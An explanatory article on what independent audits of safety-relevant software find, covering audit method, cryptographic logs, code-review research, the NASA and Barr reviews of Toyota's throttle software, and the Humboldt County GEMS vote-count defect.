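# What independent audits of safety-relevant software find

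## How an independent code audit works and why authors miss defects

An independent software audit is an examination of a program by people who neither wrote it nor answer to those who did. Companies, governments and open-source projects commission these audits for software whose failure could do serious harm, such as programs that control a car's throttle, count votes, encrypt a disk or record what an automated system has done. The auditors read the source code (the text that programmers write), run the program, and write up each defect or weakness as a *finding*. Those who pay for the audit hope to gain *assurance*, which is confidence that the software has some stated property, justified by evidence that others can examine.

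Auditors and developers usually work together. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, sets out the aim in *When Policy meets Execution* (2022): independent experts examine a project's code, tools and practices, then work with its maintainers on findings and fixes. The auditors make their own judgments, but they need the developers' help to understand the project.

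Most of what follows uses an invented example, a hospital program that doctors use to open patients' files. The program should enter every opening in an *audit log*, a record of events that lets someone check later what happened. Doctors can read a file on screen or print it, and administrators can export many files at once.

### The steps of an audit

Before anyone reads code, the two sides agree on the *scope*, which is the code, version, configuration and questions that the audit covers. If the hospital's scope leaves out the export tool, a clean report does not cover exports. Sigma Prime, an audit firm, sets aside one to three business days to agree on the scope and confirms the exact version, the main risks and any exclusions. The exact version matters because programmers keep changing their code, and a verdict on one version may not hold for a later one. *How to prepare for a security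 review*, a guide for developers, advises them to freeze one version, list the files for review and check on a fresh machine that their build instructions work. The auditors also need access. *Software Assurance*, the security firm Trail of Bits' account of its own process, mentions source code, credentials and documentation.

The auditors next write a *threat model*, a description of what could go wrong and who could cause it. At the hospital, an outsider might try to get in, a curious employee might look up a neighbour, and an administrator might want to remove traces from the log. The auditors examine a different part of the code for each of these people. Wooste (2025), in *OpenSSF Scorecard Audit is Complete!*, describes an audit of Scorecard, an open-source tool that checks the security practices of software projects. The auditors first modelled the threats to five code repositories,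 then used the threat models to guide their reading.

Auditors read the code to find places where it doesn't match what its developers believe about it. An auditor of hospital software, for example, would list every route to a patient's file and check whether each one reaches the function that writes the log.

Tools help with the parts that are too large or too dull for a human reader. *Static analysis* checks code for suspicious patterns without running it, while *fuzzing* feeds a program large amounts of odd input to see what breaks. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveys 246 static analysers for security alone. People still have to sort the tools' output. *SeRe* (2026), a paper about security in code review, cites work by Charoenwet and colleagues in which a combination of static analysers detected more vulnerabilities, but 76% of the warnings were irrelevant. When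 SRLabs, a security firm, audited OpenVPN 2.7, a program for encrypted network connections, its staff combined targeted reading with static analysis and wrote new fuzzing programs for entry points that earlier ones had not covered.

Auditors also install and use the system. CNCF's *notary project completes its second audit* (2025) reports that the company Quarkslab did this with Notation, a tool for signing software and checking signatures. Running the software can expose problems that a reader of the source code would overlook, such as a setting that turns off a protection in the version people install.

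The auditors then rate each finding. The Notation audit produced eleven findings, of which one was medium severity, one low and nine informational. The total is nearly useless without the ratings. Trail of Bits' *anatomy of a report*, a sample report that is also advertising, scores each finding separately for severity (how much harm could follow) and difficulty (how hard the defect is to reach). Both scores are needed because a moderate defect that anyone could trigger may deserve attention before a severe one that almost no one could. The sample also lists the effort on its cover, ten person-weeks by four engineers, which helps a reader judge how much a short list of findings means.

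Developers sometimes dispute the ratings. OSTIF, a non-profit that arranges audits for open-source projects, mediates these disputes and has reports revised until all parties are happy. This probably catches errors in the reports, because the developers know their system best, but it also means the public reads wording that both sides have negotiated.

The report explains each finding and proposes a fix, often a quick repair plus a deeper change that would prevent similar mistakes. After the developers make their repairs, the auditors do a *retest*. In the sample from Trail of Bits, the retest page lists two findings as fixed in a later version and a third as open, with the risk accepted. So a known defect can remain in the software after the audit is complete and its report is public.

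### How an audit differs from other checks

Developers test their own program to check that it does what they expect. A developer at the hospital's supplier, for example, opens a file on screen and finds the new line in the log. The test passes, but it covers only one way of reaching the file.

Colleagues review a change before it enters the main body of code. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) describes this as a light, frequent process: the author submits a small change with a description, and other developers read it without running the software, comment, and accept it, reject it or ask for more work. The reviewers didn't write the change, but they usually belong to the same team and share the author's understanding of the system. They also see the change and may never look at the whole system. Someone reviewing this week's work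 on the log has no particular reason to open the export tool, if that was written three years ago.

In a penetration test, specialists attack a running system within agreed limits, often without its source code, and report any ways they found to break in. A successful attack proves that the system can be breached, but the system may still be vulnerable if every attack fails. A tester who is trying to get at patients' files may also not notice that when an authorised administrator exported them, the system didn't log it.

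Certification compares a product or an organisation with the written requirements of a standard. How deep the comparison goes depends on the standard. If the standard requires only that the program keep an access log, an inspector who sees a log with plausible entries can mark the requirement as met.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls for matters such as security and confidentiality. In the fuller version, the accountant also tests whether the company operated those controls over a period of months. She might ask for proof that a manager at the company looked through the access log every month, but she would not normally read the code to find out whether the log was complete. SOC 2 reports and code audits are both independent. Brian Kuan, who wrote a logging tool, argues for such independence in Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, saying that a vendor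 that hands over its own logs and asks for trust breaks "the oldest rule in assurance".

### Digests, hash chains, signatures and keys

Much safety-relevant software relies on a few cryptographic devices, and several well-known audit findings turn on what those devices do not prove.

A *digest*, or hash, is a short fingerprint that a fixed calculation produces from a piece of data. One common calculation, SHA-256, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. The digest of "Hello", with a capital letter, begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so someone who recorded a file's digest last year can tell whether the file has changed since. The digest doesn't show who wrote the file or whether its contents were ever true. An intruder who replaces both the file and the recorded digest will also go undetected.

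A *hash chain* is a log in which each entry contains a digest of the previous one. Suppose the hospital's log has three lines: Dr Adams opened file 12, Dr Brown opened file 7, Dr Adams opened file 30. Line two contains the digest of line one, and line three contains the digest of line two. If someone later changes "Adams" to "Clark" in line one, its digest will no longer match the copy in line two, and anyone who recalculates the digest will notice. Kuan's tool, halo-record, keeps this kind of log for *AI agents*, which are AI models that act through software tools, such as by running code or opening files.

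But a hash chain cannot show that an event was never entered. If the export tool never writes to the log, the chain will be intact but the exports will be missing. Someone who holds the whole log can also delete Dr Brown's line, recalculate the digests that follow, and hand over a chain that passes every check. Help Net Security describes a remedy in which a witness outside the operator's control periodically stores the number of entries and the latest digest. A rebuilt log would then not match the stored figures. Even so, the witness can confirm only entries that existed when it last stored these figures, and it cannot detect an event that the program never recorded.

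A *digital signature* uses two related keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The hospital's supplier signs an update with its private key, and the hospital's computers use the public key to confirm that a holder of the private key signed the update and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not prove that the update is harmless, or that no thief has copied the private key. It also gives no protection if the receiving program skips the check. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, drew a random sample of 50 recent vulnerabilities, and in one of them the developers had forgotten to verify a signature. In other cases the program performs a check, but the check is flawed. A signature or mathematical proof is *forgeable* if it can pass verification even though the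 fact it should establish is false.

An *encryption key* is a secret value used to scramble data and unscramble it. With a toy key of 3, which moves each letter three places along the alphabet, CAB becomes FDE, and anyone who knows the key can move the letters back. Real keys have far too many possible values to guess. Some systems erase a disk by destroying its key, but this works only if no other copy survives, and the scrambled data does not reveal how many copies exist. *Reversible erasure* is deletion after which someone can still recover the data.

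### Why authors miss defects

Competent people write most of the code that auditors criticise, and they usually test it. They may miss defects because they reread their code with the same assumptions they had when they wrote it.

Liu and Böhme distinguish two ways a developer's assumption can lead to a defect. Sometimes the assumption is unreasonable. In PublicCMS, a program for managing websites, the function that cancels a payment checked that the request came from the site to which the payment belonged. The developers apparently thought this check was sufficient, but users of the same site do not own each other's payments. In other cases the assumption is sound, but the code doesn't fully implement it. The sign-in function of a program called PolarLearn gave the same error message for an unknown user as for a wrong password, a standard practice meant to keep strangers from finding out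 who has an account. But the function ran an extra password calculation only when the account existed, and the difference in response time could reveal which accounts were real. An author who rereads either function sees code that does what she intended. To find the defect, she would have to question her assumption in the first case, or consider response time, which her assumption leaves out, in the second.

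Authors also test parts in isolation. A test of the hospital's logging function may call it directly and confirm that a line appears. That test will pass whether or not the export tool calls the function. An *unattached control* is a protective function that exists in the code but that the running system does not call, or that does not receive the events it should handle. Every part of such a system can be correct on its own. For *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 developers and surveyed 182. Some of them said that interactions between parts of the code are hard to spot in a close reading of a few lines, and that some vulnerabilities appear only when the code runs.

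Authors also mostly test their code as it is meant to be used. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, reports that testers design and run more tests that confirm the expected behaviour than tests that could reveal a failure. The hospital's developers will certainly have tested that a doctor can open a file. They are less likely to have tested this when the disk that stores the log is full. If the program opens the file anyway, it leaves no record of the access. A program that *fails closed* would refuse the operation until it could complete the required step, which here is recording the access.

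Attention also affects which defects people find. When Braz and Bacchelli asked 182 respondents which issues they look for in a review, 9 mentioned security. When the questions turned to security, 111 said they always consider it. Both answers are self-reported, so the gap mainly shows that the second is weak evidence of what reviewers do.

In an experiment reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. They did not tell the reviewers that the study was about security. One version of the change contained a textbook flaw, SQL injection, in which a program puts a user's text straight into a database command. The other accepted a number without checking its limits, so that a negative value would benefit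 the user. Both flaws are failures to check input, but 52 of 80 reviewers found the SQL injection, while only 14 of 66 found the less familiar flaw.

The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which. Of the 80 people who had missed it, 20 now found it. Nearly half of those who had missed the textbook flaw found it after the warning, which suggests that they knew about this kind of flaw but had been thinking about something else. Of the 52 who had missed the unfamiliar flaw, 45 missed it again. The study used one short piece of code and volunteers from the internet, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere. None of the reviewers had written the code, but being an outsider was not enough to find the flaw. They also needed to be looking for this kind of defect and to know what it looks like.

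### The Chromium OS study

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied Chromium OS, the open-source basis of Google's operating system for laptops, whose developers must review one another's changes. They used a case-control design, a method from medicine that compares the histories of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. The researchers compared reviews in which colleagues caught a security defect with reviews in which they missed one.

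The researchers searched the comments in 404,878 reviews from March 2011 to March 2019 for 105 words connected with security. They read the promising reviews by hand and found 516 in which a reviewer had identified a security defect. For comparison, they took 239 security defects from the project's bug tracker that the project had fixed later, traced each through the version history to the changes that had introduced it, and found 374 reviews that had approved those changes. The comparison therefore covers 890 reviews.

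Whether reviewers caught a defect depended heavily on its type. They caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous and 71 of 75 failures to release a resource properly. They missed 72 of 81 defects in input checking, 58 of 66 in access control, and all 13 cases of insufficient verification that data is authentic, a category that includes unchecked signatures. Paul and colleagues suggest that reviewers do well when a few lines reveal the problem, and badly when they would have to run the code or understand a larger part of it.

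A statistical model of the reviews linked nine factors to whether reviewers caught a defect. Reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when the change touched more directories, when the file had a longer history of changes, when the file drew more comments, and when the reviewer had done more reviews in the past. They were more likely to catch it when the review took longer, when the reviewer had often reviewed that file before, when author and reviewer had frequently reviewed each other's work, and when the code was more complex. The odds of catching a defect were also about four and a half times as high if the author had marked the change as a bug fix. The number of reviewers made no significant difference. The researchers were surprised that reviewers with more past reviews were more likely to miss defects. They suggest three possible explanations: fatigue, haste, or the need for a skill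 that ordinary reviewing does not teach.

The researchers acknowledge that they studied one project, that a keyword search overlooks comments in other words, and that they measured experience only by activity within Chromium OS. The sizes of the two groups do not give a detection rate, because neither group includes defects that nobody ever found. The search words included "race" and the names of several dangerous functions, so the search was bound to find cases where reviewers caught those kinds of defects, and some of the contrast between types of defect may come from the method. The links are also correlations. Splitting a change into smaller pieces might help reviewers, or large changes might simply contain harder defects.

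According to the summary in *SeRe*, Yu and colleagues found that reviewers frequently flagged race conditions (timing errors between parallel operations) and resource leaks but often missed SQL injection. *SeRe* also cites Thompson and Wagner, who analysed 3,126 open-source projects and found fewer vulnerabilities where review was thorough, but little effect from the number of reviewers. *SecureReviewer* (2025) cites an analysis by Yu and colleagues of 430,000 review comments, in which security defects made up less than 1% of the discussion.

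All of that evidence concerns code that people wrote mostly without AI models. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched 14 developers work with AI assistants and classified 2,013 of their actions. They judged 48.8% to be biased, for example by fixation on one solution or a preference for quick results, and found bias more often in actions that involved the AI model. The percentage is uncertain because the sample was small and the researchers decided what counted as bias. The higher rate of bias in actions involving AI is consistent with an earlier experiment, cited in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe it secure. *From Preventive to Reactive* itself compares developers who learned their trade before, during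 and after the arrival of AI tools. It reports that developers are shifting their thinking about security from writing code to reviewing it, and that their trust in the assistant is poorly matched to how sensitive the code is. Reviewers would then have to catch more of the missing input and access checks, which Chromium OS reviewers often let through. AI reviewers have a related weakness, since *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) finds diagnosis harder when the missing check is not visible in the changed lines.

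## Two reviews of Toyota's throttle software that reached different conclusions

In older cars, a cable runs from the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Toyota replaced the cable with electronics in the Camry starting with the 2002 model year. Sensors measure the pedal's position, a computer calculates how far the throttle should open, and a motor moves it. Some owners complained that their cars had sped up by themselves, and two outside teams reviewed the computer's software to find out whether it could have been the cause.

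NASA engineers reviewed Toyota's throttle software in 2010 for the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) reported no software defect that would open the throttle on its own. Michael Barr, a software engineer working for people suing Toyota, later read the same code and more. In *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, his slides for a 2013 trial, he concluded that the code was defective and that its misbehaviour was a cause of unintended acceleration.

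### NASA's review

The Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, asked NASA whether the throttle system had weaknesses that could cause unintended acceleration, and whether this could realistically happen to ordinary drivers. Congress had requested the investigation, according to Automotive Fleet.

NASA started with complaints to NHTSA, which received 426,911 about all makes of car from 2000 to 2010. Experts classed 9,698 of these as unintended acceleration, of which 3,054 concerned Toyotas. That is roughly one report per 100,000 vehicles a year. Complaints did not rise consistently across Toyota's models when the company introduced the electronic throttle, but they rose after publicity. This is some evidence that the electronics were not the main cause of the complaints, but it is little help in determining whether a rare fault existed. NASA also warned that voluntary reports may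 not support accurate estimates of rates.

The software study ran from mid-April to mid-August 2010 and concentrated on the 2005 Camry with a four-cylinder engine. Its technical appendix, NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, describes the working conditions. NASA's engineers read the code on Toyota's computers, in a Toyota building and at a law firm's offices, and could not take it away. They met Toyota's engineers several times a day, with an interpreter, and submitted more than 100 formal requests for information. Toyota flew in specialists from Japan to answer them. NASA describes its access to the design and source code as unrestricted, and it also had circuit drawings and parts specifications. But NASA could not observe what happened inside the engine computer while the computer was running.

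The team ran three static analysers over the code, because each tends to find defects the others miss. It also used a *model checker*, a program that explores every possible sequence of events in a simplified model of the software. Other engineers built simulations of the throttle functions and compared them with real cars. NHTSA supplied six cars whose owners had complained, and NASA exposed them to electrical interference well above certification levels. Some engines slowed or stalled, but NASA recorded no unintended acceleration.

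NASA identified two ways the electronics might open the throttle wide without storing a fault code. Two precise electrical faults could together imitate a pressed pedal, or the main processor's software could malfunction in a way that the backup checks did not detect. The engineers found a short circuit in one owner's pedal, caused by a hair-thin growth of tin. The short circuit could make the throttle jump, but the throttle closed when the driver released the pedal. They also searched more than 280,000 lines of code and found no path that would lead to the software malfunction.

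NASA concluded in its report that no reasonable amount of testing could prove such a system free of errors, and that the absence of proof against the throttle system "does not vindicate the system". Automotive Fleet quotes Ray LaHood, the Secretary of Transportation, making a stronger claim: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." In the U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement, NASA's Michael Kirsch said only that NASA had found no evidence of an electronic cause.

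### How a throttle controller divides its work

A processor like the Camry's carries out one instruction after another, but an engine needs many jobs done at nearly the same time. Programmers split the software into *tasks*, and an operating system switches between them so fast that they appear to run together. Barr counts 24 tasks in the 2005 Camry. One turns on the spark for cylinder 1, another turns it off, and another handles wheel speed. Each task has a fixed priority, and when two are ready, the operating system runs the one with the higher priority.

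At least two tasks control the throttle. One, which Barr calls Task X, calculates how far the throttle should open, say 20%, and writes that number to memory. A motor-control task reads the number and drives the motor. Normally, the software recalculates the number every 8 milliseconds, so the throttle closes almost at once when the driver lifts her foot.

The operating system keeps a record in memory of which tasks it should run. Barr found that a change to a single bit of this record can drop a task from the schedule, which he calls *task death*. If Task X stops running this way and the other tasks continue, the motor-control task still reads the last number in memory. If that number was 50%, the throttle stays half open, and the accelerator pedal no longer has any effect.

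A *watchdog timer* is a hardware countdown that should catch failures like this. Working software keeps restarting the countdown. If the software hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the hardware resets the processor. In the Camry, a reset also cuts power to the throttle motor, and springs return the valve to a position near idle. Barr says a driver at speed would barely notice the reset.

NASA reported that the lowest-priority task restarted the watchdog's countdown. This lets the watchdog catch a higher-priority task stuck in a loop, because the lowest-priority task then never runs and the countdown expires. But a dead task uses no processor time, so the lowest-priority task still runs and restarts the countdown, and the watchdog never fires. To catch a dead task, the software would have to confirm that each task had run recently before restarting the countdown.

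Barr describes a weaker design, in which a short routine triggered by a regular clock signal restarts the countdown. This routine runs even when the tasks are overloaded, and he says that overloads of up to 1.5 seconds could go undetected. One result in his slides supports his account, since the death of the "idle task" went undetected in at least one vehicle test. If that was the lowest-priority task, as its name suggests, its death should have let the timer run out under the design NASA described. Neither design would detect the death of Task X, so the disagreement hardly matters for that task.

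### Barr's findings on task death and the monitoring chip

Barr had commented on NASA's report in early 2011. About six months later, lawyers for people suing Toyota hired him, as he recounts in Barr (2013), *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*. His team, which included three other engineers from his firm, had access to the code for several models from about 2002 to 2010. They could view it over about 18 months in a secure room in Maryland, under confidentiality agreements. The team built on NASA's work, read the code by hand, measured it with tools, and drew on vehicle tests by other specialists.

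Those tests examined what happened when individual tasks died. According to Barr's table of results, the death of 15 of the 24 tasks went undetected in at least one test, and the watchdog caught the death of only one. Many of the 15 look relatively harmless. For example, the death of the spark task would probably make the engine lose power. But the death of Task X was dangerous. In one test with cruise control set to 68 miles per hour, the throttle stuck, the car passed 90, and no safety function acted for 30 seconds.

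NASA had counted five fail-safe modes in the Camry, including one that cuts the fuel when engine speed exceeds 2,500 revolutions per minute and the driver's foot is off the pedal. NASA described this mode as a general safeguard against failures that other checks might miss, except software faults. Barr found that all five modes ran inside Task X, as did most of the code that records faults. When Task X stopped running, the modes were still in the code but were no longer called.

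This makes NASA's theoretical malfunction look more likely. NASA had listed what would have to happen together: the software opens the throttle with the pedal released, the fuel cut stays inactive, something keeps restarting the watchdog, the memory hardware reports no error and the monitoring chip detects nothing. The death of Task X could by itself disable the fuel cut and go undetected by both the watchdog and the chip, so these conditions need not arise separately. NASA also reasoned that a wrong value would have to persist even though the software refreshed most sensor and control data at least every 16 milliseconds. That refresh corrects a wrong value only if the task that performs it is still running.

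The monitoring chip is a second processor that checks the main one. NASA understood that the chip did not repeat the main processor's calculations, but still described it as a defence against a failed main processor. Barr reports that NASA never received the chip's source code. In a 2012 deposition, a Toyota witness named Ishii said that Toyota had not received the code either and had not reviewed the design of the software.

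Barr's team did read the chip's code, which came from the supplier Denso. Barr argues that three of the chip's checks were useless after Task X died, because the chip then had no information about what the driver wanted. Another check, the "brake echo", reacted only to a change at the brake pedal, so a driver who was already braking when the task died, even lightly, had to take her foot off the brake completely before the check would act. In a test at about 45 miles per hour, more than 30 seconds passed without any fail-safe acting. Barr says that a simple extra rule would have helped, which was to reset the main processor if the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. He says the chip already had the memory and inputs to do this.

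### What could kill a task

Barr attributes task death to *memory corruption*, an unwanted change to stored data. This can happen in hardware, for example when an energetic particle flips a bit from 0 to 1, or through a software bug that writes data to the wrong place.

One defence against flipped bits is *error detection and correction*, or EDAC. The memory hardware stores extra check bits with the data, which lets it repair one wrong bit and detect two. NASA stated that the memory of both processors had EDAC, and relied on this when it discussed cosmic rays. Barr reports that the main processor's memory had no such protection. He writes that NASA "was told" it did, and on a later slide asks why Toyota let NASA believe so. Barr's question blames Toyota, but neither NASA's report nor his slides identify who told NASA, or in what words. Even working EDAC would have covered only part of the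 problem because, as NASA noted, it does not correct errors made by software.

Another defence is *mirroring*, in which the software keeps a second copy of a value with every bit inverted and compares the two whenever it reads the value. Barr claims in his slides that NASA believed Toyota always did this. That is a little unfair, because NASA wrote that mirroring protected only "a subset" of the data, though it also wrote that multiple copies protected the throttle control variables. Barr found no mirror for the throttle command that Task X writes or for the operating system's record of tasks, the two places where corruption would matter most.

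Barr also found less spare memory than NASA had assumed. Whenever one function calls another, the processor puts working data on the *stack*, a reserved area of memory that was 4,096 bytes in the Camry. If calls nest too deeply, the stack overflows into the adjacent memory, which in the Camry held the operating system's data. According to Barr, Toyota told NASA that the software would use at most 41% of the stack. He calculated a maximum of 94%, which leaves about 250 bytes free instead of the roughly 2,400 that NASA would have expected. Toyota's calculation had left out some indirect calls, about 350 library and low-level functions, and the space the operating system needs when it switches tasks.

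The 94% also excludes *recursion*, in which a function calls itself and can take up more of the stack each time. Barr concludes that the stack can overflow in the worst case, but he does not document an overflow in a car on the road. Toyota included no check that would have detected one, although it did in the cheaper 2005 Corolla.

NASA counted more than 11,000 *global variables* in the code, a figure Barr also used. Many different parts of a program can read or change these values, so if one is wrong, a reviewer may have to search the whole program for the cause. Barr also rated 67 functions as too complex to test properly and counted more than 80,000 violations of MISRA-C, a set of coding rules for the car industry. NASA had checked some of the rules and found more than 7,000 violations. Code with these problems is more likely to contain hidden bugs, and the problems help explain why reading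 it took so long, but they don't prove that a throttle opened.

### The Bookout crash and the trial

In 2007, a 76-year-old woman in a 2005 Camry left a freeway in Oklahoma, sped down the off-ramp and crashed (Middleboro Review, *Embedded Expert*, 2013). She was seriously injured and her passenger died. The title page of the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) lists Jean Bookout and representatives of Barbara Schwarz's estate among the plaintiffs, and Toyota and a parts maker, Aisan, among the defendants.

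The plaintiffs had to connect the code to what happened in this one car. The vehicle tests showed what a Camry does after Task X stops running, but not how often Task X stops in normal driving or whether it stopped on that off-ramp. Barr admitted that he could not identify the specific software defect with certainty. He blamed the design, because a restart clears the fault and the software had stored no record of its errors. NASA had also written that Toyota's cars had no means of capturing the state of the software before an incident.

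Barr argued by elimination. Another expert had calculated that the car should have stopped in a shorter distance if the throttle had been closed. Mrs Schwarz had described an alert driver using the brakes. Photographs showed no sign that a floor mat had trapped the pedal, and inspections found no mechanical problem. The car had reportedly sped up when the driver pumped the brakes. This fits the brake echo check, which stays inactive unless the driver fully releases the pedal. Barr concluded that Task X had more likely than not died undetected.

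This kind of argument is only as strong as the evidence against other explanations. The main alternative was pedal misapplication, in which a driver presses the accelerator believing it is the brake. This also leaves no mechanical trace. NASA's review of the research found that pedal misapplication causes some unintended accelerations, but that nobody can say accurately how many. Source code cannot show which pedal a driver pressed, and in the Bookout case the evidence against pedal misapplication came mostly from the eyewitness and the stopping distance.

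Toyota had several answers to Barr. In a separate federal case in August 2013, it asked the court to strike his report, arguing that the plaintiffs were introducing a new theory of the defect. Their lawyer replied that Barr was only supplementing earlier testimony, according to Bronstad (2013), in *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug*. Ishii said in his deposition that all software has bugs and that the question is whether a bug is important. This is a fair point, and it is why the vehicle tests carry more weight than the 80,000 rule violations. Toyota's expert pointed to the system's layers of protection and called the brake echo a designed fail-safe. Barr answered that nobody would design a fail-safe that requires a driver in an emergency to take her foot off the brake. The expert's statements come from Barr's slides, an opponent's summary that may leave out the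 expert's best arguments.

The jury found for the plaintiffs, and Middleboro Review suggests that Barr's testimony may have been decisive. A civil jury needs to find only that the plaintiffs' account is more likely true than not. This one considered a single crash, so its verdict does not show how many of the other complaints had the same cause. The verdict also does not contradict NASA, which said that such a malfunction could occur but that its team had not found one.

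### What access and scope explain

Some of the disagreement comes from what each team could examine. Barr had the monitoring chip's code, which NASA lacked. NASA used Toyota's figure for stack use and had four months to review the software, which its appendix describes as a "limited amount of available time". Barr had 18 months, though this is calendar time and overstates the hours spent reading code. He could also start where NASA had stopped.

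The teams also addressed different questions. NASA excluded faults in timing margins and Toyota's processes for managing hazards from its scope. Barr criticised those processes at length, including weak code review and the lack of a bug-tracking system. NASA also required its formal findings to be supported both by vehicle tests and by complaints, warranty records or physical evidence. A fault like the one Barr described, a dead task that disappears when the driver restarts the engine, leaves little evidence of that kind and would have been unlikely to qualify.

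But access explains only part of the difference. The watchdog code, the placement of the fail-safes and the unmirrored throttle command were in the main processor's software, which NASA had. NASA might also have learned from part specifications that the memory lacked EDAC. Its team had the necessary skill, since it included specialists in software reliability and the inventor of the model checker it used. A more likely explanation is that the team modelled how the throttle functions behave when every task runs, but did not examine what happens when a task silently stops.

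The reviews also differed in who paid for them. Lawyers for one side hired Barr, and an expert at trial has an incentive to offer a definite cause, which is a reason for caution about his opinion on the crash. This incentive matters less for claims such as the missing EDAC, which Toyota's engineers could have refuted by producing the chip's specification.

The public can check very little of this. In May 2011 the product safety consultancy Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how it and NASA had reached their conclusions. The number of tasks is blank in the public copy of NASA's software appendix, and Barr's team read the code under confidentiality agreements. To check which of the two descriptions of the watchdog is correct, someone would need to see code that Toyota has kept secret.

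## Vote-counting software whose audit log did not record deletions

Volunteers in Humboldt County, California, discovered a serious defect in vote-counting software by recounting the county's paper ballots. They did this without seeing any of the software's code, whereas the argument over Toyota's throttle depended on code that few people could read.

The software was the Global Election Management System (GEMS), which adds up votes from touch-screen machines and from optical scanners that read paper ballots. Its maker, Premier Election Solutions, was called Diebold Election Systems until 2007. More than 1,400 election districts in 31 states used GEMS, according to *Diebold Admits Systemic Audit Log Failure; State Vows Inquiry* (Zetter, 2009). In the general election of 4 November 2008, Humboldt's copy lost 197 valid ballots. State officials checked the audit logs to find out how this happened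 and learned that GEMS did not log ballot deletions.

### How one deletion could remove another batch

Humboldt's staff scanned vote-by-mail ballots in stacks, called *decks* in GEMS. If the paper jams halfway through a deck, for example, the operator can delete the deck from the system and scan it again. Deletion is an ordinary part of counting, and Zetter reports that Humboldt's officials deliberately deleted more than two dozen decks during this election.

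GEMS numbered the first deck zero. Route Fifty's *Flaw in vote-tallying software silently deletes votes* (2009) explains that version 1.18.19, which Humboldt used, could drop Deck 0 when an operator deleted a later deck. Suppose Deck 0 holds 197 ballots, and Decks 1 and 2 hold 200 each. Deck 2 jams, so the operator deletes it and scans it again. GEMS should now hold 597 ballots, but if the error occurs it holds only 400. The operator gets no warning and has no obvious reason to recheck Deck 0, which scanned without trouble.

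The state confirmed the figure of 197 and called the error the "Deck Zero" anomaly. It could not reconstruct exactly what had set off the error in Humboldt. Lowell Finley, the deputy secretary of state responsible for voting technology, testified that "critical information was simply never recorded".

### How the volunteers found the missing ballots

The Humboldt County Election Transparency Project puts every ballot through a second scanner after the official count and publishes the images online, according to *New error found in county election results*, from the Office of Rep. Mike Thompson. Anyone can download the images and count them with open-source software written by Mitch Trachtenberg, one of the volunteers. *SoS hearing reveals audit log unreliable in all GEMS versions* (2009), an account by someone who attended the state's hearing, credits the county and the volunteers jointly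 for this extra audit.

The second count included 197 ballots from a single precinct that were missing from the official results. The county had already certified those results, according to *Software glitch yields inaccurate election results* (Greenson, 2008). Carolyn Crnich, the county's registrar of voters, said the missing ballots would not have changed the outcome of any race. The county corrected its figures, and Crnich informed the Secretary of State's office.

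Scanning every ballot helped the project find the problem. An audit that hand-counts a random 1% of precincts has only a 1% chance of including the one precinct where ballots are missing. No race was close enough for 197 ballots to matter, so the results would not have prompted a recount either.

In a statement on 4 December, Trachtenberg (2008) argued that votes are too important to be counted by secret code. Someone might have found the Deck Zero error earlier if the code had been public, though readers of public code can also overlook defects. In Humboldt, the second count revealed the error while the code was still secret.

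### What the logs left out

The volunteers' count showed that ballots were missing. The problem with the logs emerged separately, after *Wired*, the magazine for which Zetter was writing, obtained Humboldt's GEMS logs through a public records request. In January 2009 the magazine reported that the logs did not record the two dozen or more decks that officials had deleted on purpose. The Secretary of State's report on GEMS 1.18.19, published in early March, described the same gap and also found that some recorded events had the wrong date and time.

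At a public hearing in Sacramento on 17 March, Justin Bales, a service manager at Premier, confirmed that no version of GEMS logged such deletions. Neither *Wired* nor the state's report had established whether other versions had the same gap. Bales said the logs had not changed since the software was created more than a decade earlier, and that the company had not yet done anything about the problem.

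Finley's staff had also found a "clear" button in two of the logs, which let officials erase them. Bales explained that a few counties used the database from one election as a template for the next, and that the button let them empty the old log after copying. A copied database needs a fresh log, but the button also worked on the log of an election the county had just held, where the entries might be the only evidence of what had gone wrong. Premier removed the button from a later version.

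Bales said Premier had meant no harm and that the logging of deletions "was just not in the initial program". The Cooperative Computing Lab's *Audit Trails in Voting Machines*, a 2009 university blog post, guesses that the company learned its machines had to produce an audit trail, managers asked for a log file, and the programmers added a few lines to their existing debugging logs. A debugging log helps a programmer find out why a program failed, so there is little reason for it to record a deletion that worked as the operator asked. An election auditor would want to know about that deletion because it removed votes from the count. The post was written without inside knowledge, but its guess is consistent with what Bales said.

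### Why an integrity check would not have helped

If GEMS had kept its log as a hash chain with an outside witness, officials could have detected that someone had emptied it with the clear button. The same precaution would not have revealed the missing deletions. Suppose that in the example of the three decks the log has an entry for each scan:

| What happened | What the log contains |
|---|---|
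| Operator scans Deck 0 (197 ballots) | Deck 0 scanned |
| Operator scans Deck 1 (200 ballots) | Deck 1 scanned |
| Operator scans Deck 2 (200 ballots) | Deck 2 scanned |
| Operator deletes Deck 2 | nothing |
| GEMS drops Deck 0 | nothing |
| Operator scans Deck 2 again | Deck 2 scanned |

All four log entries are true, and nobody has changed them since GEMS wrote them, so every digest would match. But the log doesn't show why the system holds 400 ballots.

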